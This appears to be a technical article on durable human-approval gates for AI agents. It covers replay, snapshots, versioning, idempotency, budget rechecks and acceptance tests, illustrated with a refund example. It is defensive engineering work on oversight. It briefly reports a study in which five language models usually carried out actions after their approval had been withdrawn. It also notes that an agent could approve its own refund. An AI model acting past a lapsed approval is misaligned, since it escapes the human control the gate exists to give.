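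The sender of a Signal chooses its contents. In Temporal's *Approval Pattern*, the Signal includes the approver's name as ordinary text, so any program that can send the Signal can fill in the manager's name. Temporal's Principal Attribution feature gives better evidence of who sent it. According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, the service labels each event with the authenticated caller, and client code can't forge the label. The feature is in pre-release, and administrators have to turn it on.

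### Determinism and model calls

*Workflow Determinism*, a post on Temporal's community forum, states that workflow code must produce the same sequence of commands when given the same history. During replay, the worker checks this by comparing each command with the event at the same place in the history, and a mismatch raises a non-determinism error. Two refunds for the same ticket can still proceed differently, because the order database may return different data each time and the history records the difference.

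Temporal supplies its own versions of common functions so that they return the same values on replay. On line 136, `workflow.uuid4()` returns the same identifier on Monday as it did on Friday. If it returned a new random identifier on each run, `request_id` would change during Monday's replay, line 128 would ignore the manager's approval, and the request would eventually expire. Phillip's guide lists similar replacements for the clock and random numbers, and forbids network calls, file reads and database queries in workflow code.

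A call to a language model breaks the rule too, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a workflow called the model directly, the model proposed refunding $480, and the manager agreed. On Monday the replay would call the model again. If the model then proposed a replacement product, the commands would differ from the history and the workflow would stop with an error.

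A refund of $430 would be worse, because the program could pay it without anyone having approved that amount. For activities, Temporal says the worker checks that the event has the right type and the activity has the same name. The request to the manager would have the same name as on Friday, so the replay could pass this check.

Temporal's examples avoid this by running the model call as an activity. The event history then contains the model's answer from Friday, and the replay reads that answer instead of calling the model again. If a worker crashes before reporting the model's answer, the engine may call the model again, but only the answer recorded in the history affects the workflow.

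### Limits on the event history

A Temporal workflow has no time limit, and a company can have any number of them open at once, but each workflow's event history has a maximum size. Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits* sets it at 51,200 events or 50 MB, with warnings from 10,240 events or 10 MB. The service terminates a workflow that exceeds either maximum. Companies that run their own Temporal server can change these values.

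Phillip estimates that starting a workflow adds 3 events, each activity about 8, and each timer or Signal about 4. The refund workflow has five activities, one timer and one Signal, so by that estimate it uses about 51 events. An agent that handles one ticket per workflow will therefore stay far below the limit.

An agent that works through its whole queue in one workflow might. Suppose each gated step consists of two activities, one to notify the manager and one to carry out the action, together with a timer and a Signal:

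(2 × 8) + 4 + 4 = 24 events per step

51,200 / 24 ≈ 2,133 steps

So this agent would get its first warning after about 427 gated steps and reach the event limit after about 2,100. Temporal also limits a workflow to 10,000 Signals, but the agent would reach the event limit first.

The size limit can arrive much sooner, because the history stores the input and the result of every activity. A model needs the whole conversation at each turn. If each turn adds 5 kilobytes and the workflow passes the full conversation to the model-call activity, the history stores 5 kilobytes for the first turn, 10 for the second and 15 for the third. After *n* turns, these inputs add up to:

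5 × n(n + 1) / 2 kilobytes

The total passes 50 MB at turn 141. Even if every turn included both a model call and a gated step, or about 32 events per turn, the workflow would have used less than 9 percent of its event limit by then. Storing the conversation in a database and passing only a reference keeps the history small. Phillip's example does this with documents, passing a link instead of the text.

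Replay also gets slower as the history grows, and a very large history can exhaust the memory of some servers, according to a reply in the Temporal forum thread *Design for coordinator workflow with potentially large history*.

### Starting again with a fresh history

Temporal's remedy for a long history is *Continue-As-New*. The workflow ends its current run and starts a new one with an empty event history, and the developer's code passes the state that the new run needs. An agent with a queue could do this between tickets:

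```
150  if workflow.info().is_continue_as_new_suggested():
151      await workflow.wait_condition(workflow.all_handlers_finished)
152      workflow.continue_as_new(args=[state])
```

Line 151 waits until the workflow has finished processing any Signals that have already arrived. The server decides when to suggest a new run.

Continue-As-New requires the developer to list the state by hand, which replay otherwise makes unnecessary, and it is easy to forget something. Phillip's approval workflow passes an `ApprovalState` object to the new run but keeps the identifiers of processed resubmissions in a separate variable. That variable starts empty in each new run, so the workflow can't detect a repeat of a resubmission from an earlier run. The refund agent would have the same problem if it kept its daily refund total outside `state`.

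The best time for Continue-As-New is between two tickets, when the state is small. A script that stops partway through line 5 has no such boundary. A new run also separates the manager's decision from earlier events. Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, a guide to deploying new code, cites compliance audits as a case where Continue-As-New isn't possible, because the auditors need the full history.

### Changing the workflow's code during the wait

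The history contains results but not code. On Monday the worker replays Friday's events through whatever version of `run` it has, so changes made to the code over the weekend can have three effects.

Suppose a developer adds an activity, `check_fraud`, after line 134 on Saturday. When the worker replays the program on Monday, the third activity command is `check_fraud`, but the third activity in the history is `notify_reviewer`. The worker reports a non-determinism error, and the approved refund doesn't go out. Temporal describes the same failure for a research agent. The team could reset that workflow to a point before the change, but it would lose the results of model calls it had already paid for.

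A different edit could change the refund without causing an error. If the developer makes line 135 subtract the $15 delivery charge, every command still has the same name and position, but line 145 pays $465 when the manager approved $480. The Signal should therefore include the order number and amount that the manager saw, and the workflow should refuse to pay anything else.

Edits to code that comes after the wait cause no mismatch either, because the history has no events for that code. If the developer rewords line 146 on Saturday, Monday's e-mail has the new wording. This is useful when the edit corrects a mistake, but it also means an approval doesn't lock the text of the message.

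Temporal offers two ways to deal with code changes. The older is *patching*, in which both versions stay in the program:

```
160  if workflow.patched("fraud-check"):
161      await activity(check_fraud, order.id)
```

When a new workflow reaches line 160, Temporal puts a marker in its history and runs the check. Friday's workflow has no marker at that point, so the replay skips line 161 and matches the history. Once the old workflows are gone, the developer replaces the condition with a call to `deprecate_patch` and later removes that call too, according to Temporal's *Versioning*. Patches pile up when workflows run for weeks or years, according to Temporal's *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*.

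The newer method, Worker Versioning, keeps old code running alongside new code. A developer marks each type of workflow as *pinned* or *auto-upgrade*. A pinned workflow finishes on the version of the code where it started, while an auto-upgrade workflow moves to the new version and may need patches. Temporal recommends auto-upgrade for workflows that last through several deployments and don't use Continue-As-New. A refund that waits over a weekend fits that description. But pinning looks safer for an approval gate because it prevents both the non-determinism error and the unnoticed change from $480 to $465.

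With pinning, the company must keep old workers available until their last refund closes. Temporal reports when an old version has no open pinned workflows left, so the team knows when to shut down its workers. Temporal Cloud, Temporal's hosted service, currently keeps at most 100 versions per deployment. A team that deploys ten times a day would reach that limit in ten days, and if every version still had a pending refund, workers with the next version couldn't start taking tasks.

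Pinning also preserves faults, as Unison's hashes do. If Friday's code has a security hole, an administrator can use one command to move its workflows to a corrected version, but that version may need a patch to match the workflows' histories.

For AI agents that sleep for weeks between messages, the guide recommends pinning each run to one version and changing versions at Continue-As-New. This option is still in public preview. A sleeping workflow can't detect a new version until it runs a step, so an administrator who needs it to change versions has to wake it with a Signal.

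Teams can test for some of these problems by replaying stored histories through new code before they deploy it. Such a test would catch the added fraud check, but it would probably miss the changed amount because the commands would still match.

### Model-written scripts in Cloudflare's Code Mode

Temporal's versioning suits workflows that developers write and deploy. When a model writes a new script for each ticket, no worker has the code in advance. Cloudflare's Code Mode, which runs such scripts, stores the source with the journal and replays that exact source, so a deployment can't change the script while it waits for approval.

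The refund script in JavaScript would look like this:

```
170  async () => {
171    const ticket  = await support.readTicket({ id: "T-1042" });
172    const order   = await shop.lookUpOrder({ id: ticket.orderId });
173    const receipt = await shop.refund({ id: order.id, amount: order.total });
174    await support.sendEmail({ to: ticket.customer,
175      text: `Refunded $${order.total}, reference ${receipt.id}` });
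176  }
```

`support` and `shop` are *connectors*, company code that holds the credentials and carries out the calls. The developer marks a connector method that needs approval with `requiresApproval: true`, as Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* shows. The model's script contains no code for pausing.

Cloudflare gives each connector call a sequence number and logs it with its arguments. The refund takes two passes through the source:

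| Call | First pass, Friday | Second pass, Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `readTicket` | Runs, and the system records the result | Returns the recorded result |
| 2. `lookUpOrder` | Runs, and the system records the result | Returns the recorded result |
| 3. `refund` | The system records the call as pending and aborts the pass | Runs |
| 4. `sendEmail` | The script doesn't get this far | Runs |

The second pass does not involve the model. The design resembles a thermometer continuation, but it uses the aborted pass where that technique uses an exception.

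On the second pass, every logged call must have the same connector, method and arguments as before. If one differs, Code Mode ends the execution with a replay-divergence error. Suppose a script uses `Date.now()` to check an order's age, then gives a refund if the order is less than 30 days old and sends a voucher otherwise. On Friday the order is 29 days old, so the script requests the refund. When the script is replayed on Monday, the order is 32 days old, so the third call is now `sendEmail`, with a voucher. This doesn't match the log, so the execution ends. The customer gets neither the voucher nor the refund the manager approved, and the agent has to start over.

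The model can prevent this by wrapping the date in `codemode.step()`, which records the value on the first pass and returns it on the second. It is unclear how reliably models do this, and Cloudflare reports no measurements. A host could reduce the risk by replacing the clock and the random-number generator with recorded versions, as Temporal does for its workflows.

Replay can also diverge when a script starts several connector calls at once with `Promise.all()`, because the calls may arrive in a different order on the second pass and receive different sequence numbers. Cloudflare recommends making calls one at a time in scripts that might pause, although this loses some of the speed that makes scripts attractive.

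Code Mode compares the arguments, which makes it stricter than Temporal's check by name. If the refund changed from $480 to $465 between passes, Code Mode would stop before paying. It can't check `sendEmail` because that call has no log entry from Friday, so a script that put the current date in the message would send Monday's date.

Code Mode can also repeat some reads on each pass instead of recording their results. Cloudflare intends this for large results that are easy to fetch again, and it doesn't allow the setting for calls that need approval. If `lookUpOrder` used this setting and the order's total changed over the weekend, the refund would have a new amount and the execution would stop with a divergence error, which would be a crude way to detect an outdated approval.

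Some of Code Mode's rules limit what an approval gate can do:

- Rejecting the refund ends the execution. The script never receives a refusal, so it can't offer a replacement, and the model has to write another script.
- The system marks paused executions that have waited too long as rejected. An application that wants to treat an expired request differently from a refused one has to record the difference itself.
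- In Cloudflare's example, the application approves an execution by its identifier alone, without naming the call. If a script requests two refunds and two managers both open the first request, the second click could approve the second refund, which neither has seen. The application should check which call is pending before it passes on an approval.
- Each recorded value can have at most 1,000,000 characters. The system can't shorten a longer one, because the script would then see different data on the second pass, so the execution fails.

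Code Mode uses replay to resume after approvals, not to recover from crashes. If the server stops on Monday after the refund but before the e-mail, the execution stays marked as running until a maintenance job marks it as failed, and the customer gets the refund but no e-mail. A Temporal workflow would continue from its history on another worker.

### Snapshot and replay compared

The sizes of the journal and the snapshot depend on the script. A script that reads 1,000 tickets and keeps only their total has a large journal and a small snapshot, while one that builds a large table from a single number has the opposite. For the refund script, both are a few kilobytes.

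A reviewer can read a journal more easily than a snapshot. The journal lists the operations the script has performed so far, usually with their arguments and results, so the manager can see which ticket and order led to the $480 refund. It doesn't list the script's variables, but a developer can recover them by replaying the script in a debugger up to line 5. A snapshot holds the variables directly, but in a format that only its interpreter can read, and may no longer contain the steps that produced them.

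| | Snapshot | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Language support | Needs an interpreter that can save its own state, such as Monty, or a compiler that rewrites the program | Works in most languages, if every side effect goes through the engine |
| Determinism | Code before the pause doesn't run again, so it needn't be deterministic | All unrecorded code must give the same results on every run |
| Stored size | Grows with the data in memory at the pause | Grows with every recorded result since the start |
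| Code changes during the wait | The saved script stays the same, but a new interpreter may fail to load it | Changed code may fail to match the journal, or may change a value unnoticed, unless the system keeps the old version |
| Inspection by a reviewer | Shows the current values, with special tools | Shows the operations and their results as a readable list |

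## Resuming correctly and testing the gate

The company may have saved the refund script as a snapshot, a stored Unison function or a journal. The work between the manager clicking "approve" on Monday and line 6 is nearly the same in all three cases. Even if the gate saved the script perfectly, it can still pay the customer twice, or pay from a budget that other refunds used up on Sunday.

### From the click to the resumed script

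The function below replaces the short `decide` in lines 19 to 26. Each request is now a database row. The gate creates the row on Friday with the order number, the amount, a deadline, an idempotency key and a digest. The digest is a hash of the operation and arguments that the manager's page displays.

```
180  def decide(request_id, decision, session):
181      reviewer = authenticate(session)
182      program = load_program(request_id)      # fails before any money moves
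183      with db.transaction():
184          r = db.lock(request_id)
185          if not may_decide(reviewer, r):     return "not allowed"
186          if decision.digest != r.digest:     return "different request"
187          if r.status != "pending":           return r.status
188          r.decision, r.reviewer = decision, reviewer
189          if now() > r.deadline:              r.status = "expired"
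190          elif not decision.approved:         r.status = "refused"
191          elif not still_valid(r):            r.status = "stale"
192          else:
193              reserve(r.budget, r.amount)
194              r.status, r.first_try = "paying", now()
195      finish(r, program)
196
197  def finish(r, program):
198      if r.status == "paying":
199          receipt = pay(r.order_id, r.amount, key=r.key)
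200          with db.transaction():
201              r.receipt, r.status = receipt, "paid"
202              record_spending(r.budget, r.amount)
203      program.resume(answer_for(r))
204      close(r)
```

| Step | Lines | Fault that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the reviewer | 181, 185 | The agent, or a stranger with the link, approves the refund |
| Match the decision to the operation and arguments | 186 | A yes to a $20 refund releases $480 |
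| Record the decision once | 184, 187, 188 | Two clicks start two payments |
| Recheck the facts | 189 to 193 | The company pays after the budget has gone or the customer has withdrawn the complaint |
| Perform the action under an idempotency key | 199 | A retry after a crash pays again |
| Store the result | 200 to 202 | A restart loses the receipt, and the script can't continue |
| Resume the script | 203, 204 | The customer has the money but no e-mail |

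The payment comes after the first transaction because a payment service can't take part in a database transaction. Holding the database lock during a slow network call would also block every other refund that draws on the same budget.

Temporal stores the receipt in its event history and resumes the program by replay, so it handles the last two steps. The developer still has to write the first four and choose the key.

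### Checking who decided and what they saw

The link in the manager's inbox identifies the request but not the person who opens it, so line 181 needs a login or a signed decision. The process that runs the model's script must not be able to produce either, or the agent could approve its own refund. Frameworks tend to leave this check to the application. In LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, the application resumes a paused run by supplying the run's thread ID and an answer, according to LangChain's *Interrupts*. The thread ID locates the saved state but doesn't verify who sent the answer.

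The answer also needs checking. LangChain's example tests it with `if is_approved:`, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the refund would go ahead if a web form sent the text "no" instead of `False`. Since version 1.2.12, developers can declare a type for the answer, and LangGraph validates the answer against it unless the type is supplied as a plain JSON Schema.

Line 186 ties the decision to one operation with one set of arguments. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published security advisories for fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the action the product took, even though nothing had changed in the meantime. In the other 5, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. These cases show that a mismatch between approval and action can happen without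 an attacker or a long wait, but the counts don't measure how often such faults occur.

A gate can also check every condition and still give the wrong result if it checks them separately. Suppose the manager approves a $480 refund on version 7 of the order. Someone then corrects the order, creating version 8, and a second manager approves the refund for that version but withdraws her approval an hour later. The first approval is still live, and the second is for the current version. A gate that looks for a live approval and then for an approval of the current version finds both, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy all the conditions at once, at the moment the action takes effect. The listing does this by reading everything from one row.

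Lines 184 to 188 handle two clicks that reach two servers at the same time. The first server locks the row and changes its status to "paying". The second waits for the lock, finds that the request is no longer pending, and returns the current status. The `pop` in the earlier gate gave this protection only within one process.

### A crash after the payment

Suppose the payment service sends the $480 at 10:00 on Monday, and the company's server loses power before line 201 stores the receipt. After the restart, the row has the status "paying" and no receipt. The row would look the same if the server had crashed a moment before the payment. Paying again risks sending a second $480, and giving up risks leaving the customer with nothing.

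The idempotency key lets the server retry safely. A recovery job calls `finish` for the row, and line 199 sends the refund again with the same key. If the payment service never received the first request, it issues the refund now. If it did receive the request, it finds the key and returns the first receipt without moving any money.

This works only while the payment service remembers the key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, from the payment company's documentation, gives the rules for the first version of its interface:

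| What the recovery job finds | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The original response | The first request went through | Store the receipt and resume |
| Error 409, request still running | Another process is using the same key | Wait, then retry with the same key |
| Error 500 | The refund may or may not have happened | Look up the refund, and don't use a new key |
| More than 24 hours since the first attempt | Stripe may have deleted the key | Look up the refund, and don't retry |

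Retrying after an error 500 doesn't help, because Stripe stores that response too and returns it again. If the gate attaches the request's identifier to the refund as metadata, it can search for the refund later. If the company still can't tell what happened, Stripe advises it to contact support before repeating the operation.

The 24 hours start with the first payment request, so a weekend spent waiting for the manager doesn't use them up. But suppose she approves at 5 p.m. on Friday, the server crashes after paying, and nobody restarts it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. If Stripe has deleted the key by then, the same request counts as a new one and pays another $480. Line 194 therefore saves the time of the first attempt. Adyen, another payment company, keeps keys for at least seven days but doesn't check for duplicates across regions, and the second version of Stripe's interface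 uses a 30-day window. A durable-execution engine should stop its automatic retries before the service's window closes.

The customer can also get two e-mails if the server crashes after line 203 sends the first but before line 204 closes the request, because the recovery job then resumes the script again. To prevent this, the gate can give each later operation its own key, made from the request's identifier and the operation's position in the script. Some mail services may not accept such keys, in which case the company has to choose between risking a duplicate e-mail and risking sending none. For a refund notice, a duplicate does less harm.

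### Choosing the key

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) compares three sources for the key. The application can name the action, as in `refund:A-77`, hash the arguments, or use the identifier the agent framework assigns to each call. A framework identifier fails if the framework issues a new one when it repeats the call, because the payment service then treats the repeat as a new refund.

Naming the action after the order has the opposite weakness, because if the customer later deserves a second refund on order A-77, it will have the same key as the first. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe returns an error if a repeated key comes with different parameters. If the two refunds were for the same amount, Stripe would return the first receipt, and the script would report a second refund that never happened.

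A random key stored in the request's row avoids both problems, because each row represents one refund. It also keeps personal data out of the key, as Stripe recommends. However, resuming the script could still create the row a second time.

Khan also built a gate that records the release of an action before the action runs, and refuses any repeat. This prevents a second payment, but if the server crashed between the release and the payment, the gate would refuse the retry and the customer would get nothing. A key that the payment service itself recognizes prevents both the duplicate payment and the missed one.

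### Work that runs again on resume

Khan measured whether agent frameworks repeat work when they resume. Each test was a small program, with no language model, that performed an action, requested approval within the same step, and continued after the answer. Each action added an entry to a log, so the number of entries showed how many times it had run. Khan fixed the criterion for failure in advance and pinned the version of every framework.

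| System | Version | What it does on resuming | Times the earlier action ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, Python | 1.2.7 | Restarts the step | 2 |
| LangGraph, JavaScript | 1.4.7 | Restarts the step | 2 |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | 0.14.23 | Restores the step's progress | 1 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 1.10.0 | Reuses stored results | 1 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.17.7 | Reuses stored results | 1 |
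| Temporal | Server 1.31.2, Python SDK 1.30.0 | Replays the event history | 1 |

For Temporal, Khan shut down the worker during the wait and gave the decision to a new worker, which had to replay the whole history. He also limited each activity to one attempt so that an automatic retry couldn't affect the count.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Its results for the agent frameworks were the same in at least three separate computing environments, and those for Temporal were the same in two. The finding about LangGraph also agrees with the framework's documentation. LangChain states there that a resumed step restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again, and gives the same rule for the JavaScript version. The tests show that this repetition happens but don't measure how often it causes harm in use.

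In the refund script, the repetition could change the payment. If a developer puts lines 2 to 5 into one LangGraph step and a colleague corrects the order's total to $520 on Sunday, the step looks up the order again on Monday and pays $520, although the manager approved $480. If the step also sent the customer an acknowledgment before the pause, the customer gets it twice.

The usual remedy is to put the pause in its own step. For example, one step can read the ticket and the order, and the next can request approval with the saved values. When Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, the step with the pause restarted in every one, but actions that had already completed did not run again. A developer in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* reached the same solution but complained that it felt like ceremony forced by the runtime. A separate step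 is still safer than checking whether the step is resuming, because the only flag the developer found for that was internal and was also set when the runtime retried a step after an error.

### A $480 refund and a $500 budget

Suppose the support team has $500 left in its refund budget on Friday, and the request to the manager shows that figure. Over the weekend, other refunds use $200. On Monday she approves the $480 refund based on Friday's figure. Her approval was right for Friday's budget but is now stale. If the gate pays without rechecking the budget, the team will have spent $680, which is $180 too much.

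| Method | During the weekend | On Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck | The other $200 goes out | $200 + $480 exceeds $500, so the gate doesn't pay |
| Reserve the budget | The gate sets aside $480 and turns the other $200 away | The gate pays $480, and $20 remains |
| Ask again | The other $200 goes out | The manager sees that $300 remains and decides afresh |

Rechecking takes the least work and is the only method that every gate needs. It also works for facts that nobody can reserve, such as whether the customer has withdrawn the complaint or a colleague has already refunded the order by hand. Its drawback is that when the check fails, the customer can get nothing even though the manager approved. The check should cover only the specific facts that matter. If any edit to the order record made the approval stale, adding a delivery note would send the manager the same question again.

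A reservation keeps the approval valid but can block other customers' refunds. If the manager refuses on Monday, the gate has rejected $200 of those refunds unnecessarily. The gate must release the reservation when she refuses or the request expires. A request without a deadline could keep the money reserved indefinitely.

Asking again makes sense when the new facts require judgment. The manager might raise the limit, or might offer $300, in which case the agent would write a new script for the smaller amount. But asking again starts another wait, and the budget can change during that wait too.

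A recheck can go stale if another refund goes through between the check and the payment. In the listing, lines 191 and 193 belong to the same transaction, so an approved request always has $480 set aside for the second or two that the payment takes.

The gate has to make this check itself. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain and the OpenHands development kit carry out approved calls without rereading the approval or any outside facts. He also gave five language models tasks in which an approval became invalid partway through, with the authorization rule stated in the prompt. When they were not told of the change, all five usually went ahead, even where a simple lookup would have revealed it.

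### Experiments with stateful governance

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, study this problem for many agents at once. Their smallest example is a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both check the budget and find that 9 credits have been spent, so both transfers go through and the team has spent 11. A database detects no conflict because the two transfers change different accounts.

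They define correctness by comparison with a system that handles one request at a time. Let S<sub>i</sub> be the facts that the policy depends on just before request *i*, such as the amount spent so far. Then some order of the requests must exist in which

decision<sub>i</sub> = policy(request<sub>i</sub>, S<sub>i</sub>)

S<sub>i+1</sub> = S<sub>i</sub> after the action if the decision is "allow", and S<sub>i</sub> unchanged if it is "deny"

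The order must also respect real time, so a request that begins after another has finished comes after it. Peng and Wu call this *policy-state serializability*. Under this definition, Monday's decision on the $480 refund has to take into account the $200 already spent.

Their prototype, MasuGate, achieves this with named scopes. The company's developers declare which facts each policy reads and which facts each action changes. Reading the refund budget and paying a refund would both carry the scope `team-budget:support`. For each request, MasuGate collects the scopes, locks them, evaluates the policy and commits the action before it releases the locks. Requests from teams with separate budgets share no scope and can run at the same time. If a request has to wait for a person's approval, MasuGate can recheck the policy on resuming, hold the scope so that competing requests wait, or reserve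 the amount.

The first experiment sent 256 transfers to a budget with room for 50. MasuGate allowed exactly 50. Without coordination, about 80 went through, and the result was the same with Cedar, a policy engine, when the calling program looked up the budget and passed it in as a number.

In a second experiment, Peng and Wu ran 64 clients for up to 64 teams, made a tenth of the transfers wait one second for approval, and added competing transfers from the same budgets. Every waiting approval became invalid under rechecking, and none did under holds or reservations. The workload was built to cause conflicts, so a company with spare room in its budget would lose far fewer approvals under rechecking. Protecting approvals also slowed other work. With 64 teams, 18 percent of the unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait under rechecking, compared with 12.4 percent under reservations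 and 7.5 percent under holds. Peng and Wu attribute this to queueing in the prototype. With eight teams or fewer, all the unrelated transfers finished under each method.

The third experiment simulated purchasing with 256 scripted workflows, again without a language model. The workflows shared budgets and stock, and a fifth of them needed approval.

| System | Purchases made | Valid purchases |
|---|---|---|
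| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate with rechecking | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Averaged over five runs, about 18 percent of the purchases under Microsoft's toolkit and 38 percent under Omnigent were based on facts that had changed. Microsoft's toolkit kept every agent within its daily cost limit because it checks and charges that limit in one step. It made errors with the team budgets and the stock, which that mechanism did not cover.

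Locking by scope added little overhead in a separate speed test. When each transfer took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86.4 transfers a second, compared with 52.7 for a single lock around everything. A hand-written database transaction was about 7 percent faster than MasuGate, but it puts the policy in the program code, so every policy change requires changing trusted code.

The designers tested their own prototype on one machine, with approvals that took a second, though a real approval might take a weekend. The guarantee also depends on declarations that no tool can fully check. MasuGate can't protect the budget if a developer forgets to give an action the budget's scope, or if a colleague issues a refund directly in the database.

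For refunds, the largest gap is that every action in the experiments took place inside PostgreSQL, whereas a real payment happens at another company. Peng and Wu outline a solution but leave its design and testing to future work. They suggest reserving the budget, storing the intended action, calling the outside service with an idempotency key, and then spending or releasing the reservation depending on the outcome. Lines 193 to 202 follow this outline. If nobody can tell whether the customer received the $480, the reservation should stay in place until someone finds out.

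### One gate for every sensitive operation

Khan also found that a pause often covers only its own branch of a program, so operations that the program started in parallel can go ahead while the person decides. Suppose that, to save time, the agent writes a refund script that issues the refund and sends the e-mail in parallel. The refund waits for the manager, but the e-mail needs no approval, so on Friday the customer is told about a refund that the manager may refuse on Monday.

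All the sensitive operations of a run should therefore pass through one gate, including those that need no approval themselves. Before the gate carries out any of them, it looks at the state of the whole run:

```
210  on any sensitive operation op(v) from run:
211      if run.cancelled:          refuse op(v)
212      if run.has_open_request:   hold op(v) until the decision
213      if needs_approval(op, v):  open a request
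214      else:                      carry out op(v)
```

Line 212 holds the e-mail while the refund is pending. If the manager refuses the refund, the gate should reject the e-mail too, because the script wrote it before the manager decided. Reading a ticket or an order changes nothing, so reads don't have to wait. The gate can run on several servers, as long as they share one record of each run and lock it while they check it.

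The rule applies complete mediation, an old principle of computer security that requires a system to check every access, with no way around the check. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces the principle and its name to Saltzer and Schroeder. Their principle of fail-safe defaults also applies, so if the script can't reach the gate, the refund must not happen. Khan tested this by killing his gate's process during a session, and the next action failed instead of running unchecked.

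### Acceptance tests

Six tests cover the faults above. They need a stand-in for the payment service that stores keys and counts payments, a mailbox that keeps every message, and a clock the tester can set. The tester should count payments at the stand-in, because the gate's database might record one payment when the service has made two. Each test starts with the $480 refund waiting for approval.

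| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Restart during the wait | Stops every process, starts the system on another machine, then approves | One payment of $480 and one e-mail |
| Approve twice | Sends two approvals to two servers at the same moment | One payment and one e-mail; the second click shows the current status |
| Reject | Refuses with a reason, then tries to approve the same request | No payment; the script receives the reason; the late approval changes nothing |
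| Let the request expire | Moves the clock past the deadline, then approves | No payment; the script receives an expiry, not a refusal |
| Change the budget | Requests $200 of other refunds during the wait, then approves | Spending never exceeds $500 |
| Change the code | Deploys a new version during the wait, then approves | A payment of $480 or none, never another amount |

The restart test should also confirm that the manager doesn't receive a second request. The test matters more for a suspended script than for a running agent. Khan's gate doesn't write undecided requests to disk, on the grounds that an agent can submit them again. A suspended script can't resubmit its request, so if the gate loses it, the refund stays pending forever. The tester should then repeat the test with a crash just after the stand-in has paid. The e-mail must contain the first receipt's reference, and the count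 must still be one.

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer, so an application built on it has to supply its own timer for the expiry test. Khan added a half-second timer to his gate. The timer rejected the waiting action, and a valid approval that arrived later had no effect. The refund gate needs line 189 as well as a timer, because the manager might click after the deadline but before the timer has run.

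The budget test has two correct outcomes, and the team should decide in advance which one it wants. A gate that rechecks pays the $200 refund and then doesn't pay the $480 one, while a gate that reserves rejects the $200 refund and pays the $480 one. A second version of the test submits two $480 refunds and approves both at the same moment. A gate that rechecks should pay exactly one of them, and a gate that reserves should reject the second as soon as the script requests it.

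For the code test, the new version could lower the refund to $465, as in the earlier edit, and reword the e-mail. A saved snapshot or a pinned workflow should pay $480 and send the old wording. A workflow that replays through the new code should stop before it pays.

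## Estimating and reducing the cost of waiting

Even a gate that passes all six tests makes the customer wait for the manager. If the agent requests the refund at 18:30 and she answers at 09:00 the next morning, the wait is 14.5 hours, and it has four costs:

| Cost | What the company loses | Does saving the script as data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The customer gets the money and the e-mail a day late | No |
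| Idle computing | A blocked script occupies memory all night | Yes, almost entirely |
| Lost model context | The model has to process its whole conversation again | No |
| Reviewer attention | The manager spends time on the request and may read the next one less carefully | No |

The saving on idle computing depends on the size of the machine. OpenAI charges $0.03 per 20-minute session for its smallest hosted container, which has 1 GB of memory, and $1.92 for its largest, which has 64 GB. At those rates, keeping a container open for 14.5 hours would cost about $1.30 for the smallest and $84 for the largest. The saved refund script, by comparison, takes up a few kilobytes of storage.

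### How waits add up

Let *a* be the time the agent spends working, *n* the number of gates it reaches one after another, and *w* the mean approval latency, the time from a request to the moment the program resumes. The whole task then takes

T = a + n·w

For an agent with two hours of work and six gates, the totals are:

| Mean wait | Total time | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes | 9% |
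| 20 minutes | 4 hours | 50% |
| 45 minutes | 6 hours 30 minutes | 69% |

With 45-minute waits, a faster model makes little difference. If it did the two hours of work in one hour, the task would still take five and a half hours.

One overnight request can add more waiting time than all the others combined. Suppose the manager answers five of the six requests within two minutes, but the agent sends the last at 18:30 and waits overnight for a reply. The task takes 1,000 minutes, of which 880 are waiting. The mean wait is 147 minutes, although a typical request takes two. A team that records its waits should therefore look at the median and the slowest cases as well as the mean.

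Overnight runs have the most to lose. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started a coding agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning, after it had worked until 5 a.m. A single gate at 10:30 p.m. would have stopped that run until someone woke up. (This is one anecdote on a vendor's page.)

The value of *a* should come from the agent's own logs, not from the "time horizons" published by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that this figure describes how hard the task is, not how long the model runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes.

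### One reviewer with a queue

The formula treats *w* as fixed, but it grows when many agents send requests to the same person. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, a standard result in queueing theory. If requests arrive at a rate of λ per hour and the reviewer can decide μ per hour, the mean time from a request to its decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a manager who can make ten decisions an hour, about six minutes each:

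| Requests per hour | Time she is busy | Mean time to a decision | Requests open on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |

Going from 8 to 9.5 requests an hour adds 19 percent to the manager's work but quadruples the wait, because requests sometimes arrive in clusters and a manager who is busy 95 percent of the time has almost no spare time to clear the backlog. For the agent with six gates, the change lengthens the task from 5 hours to 14.

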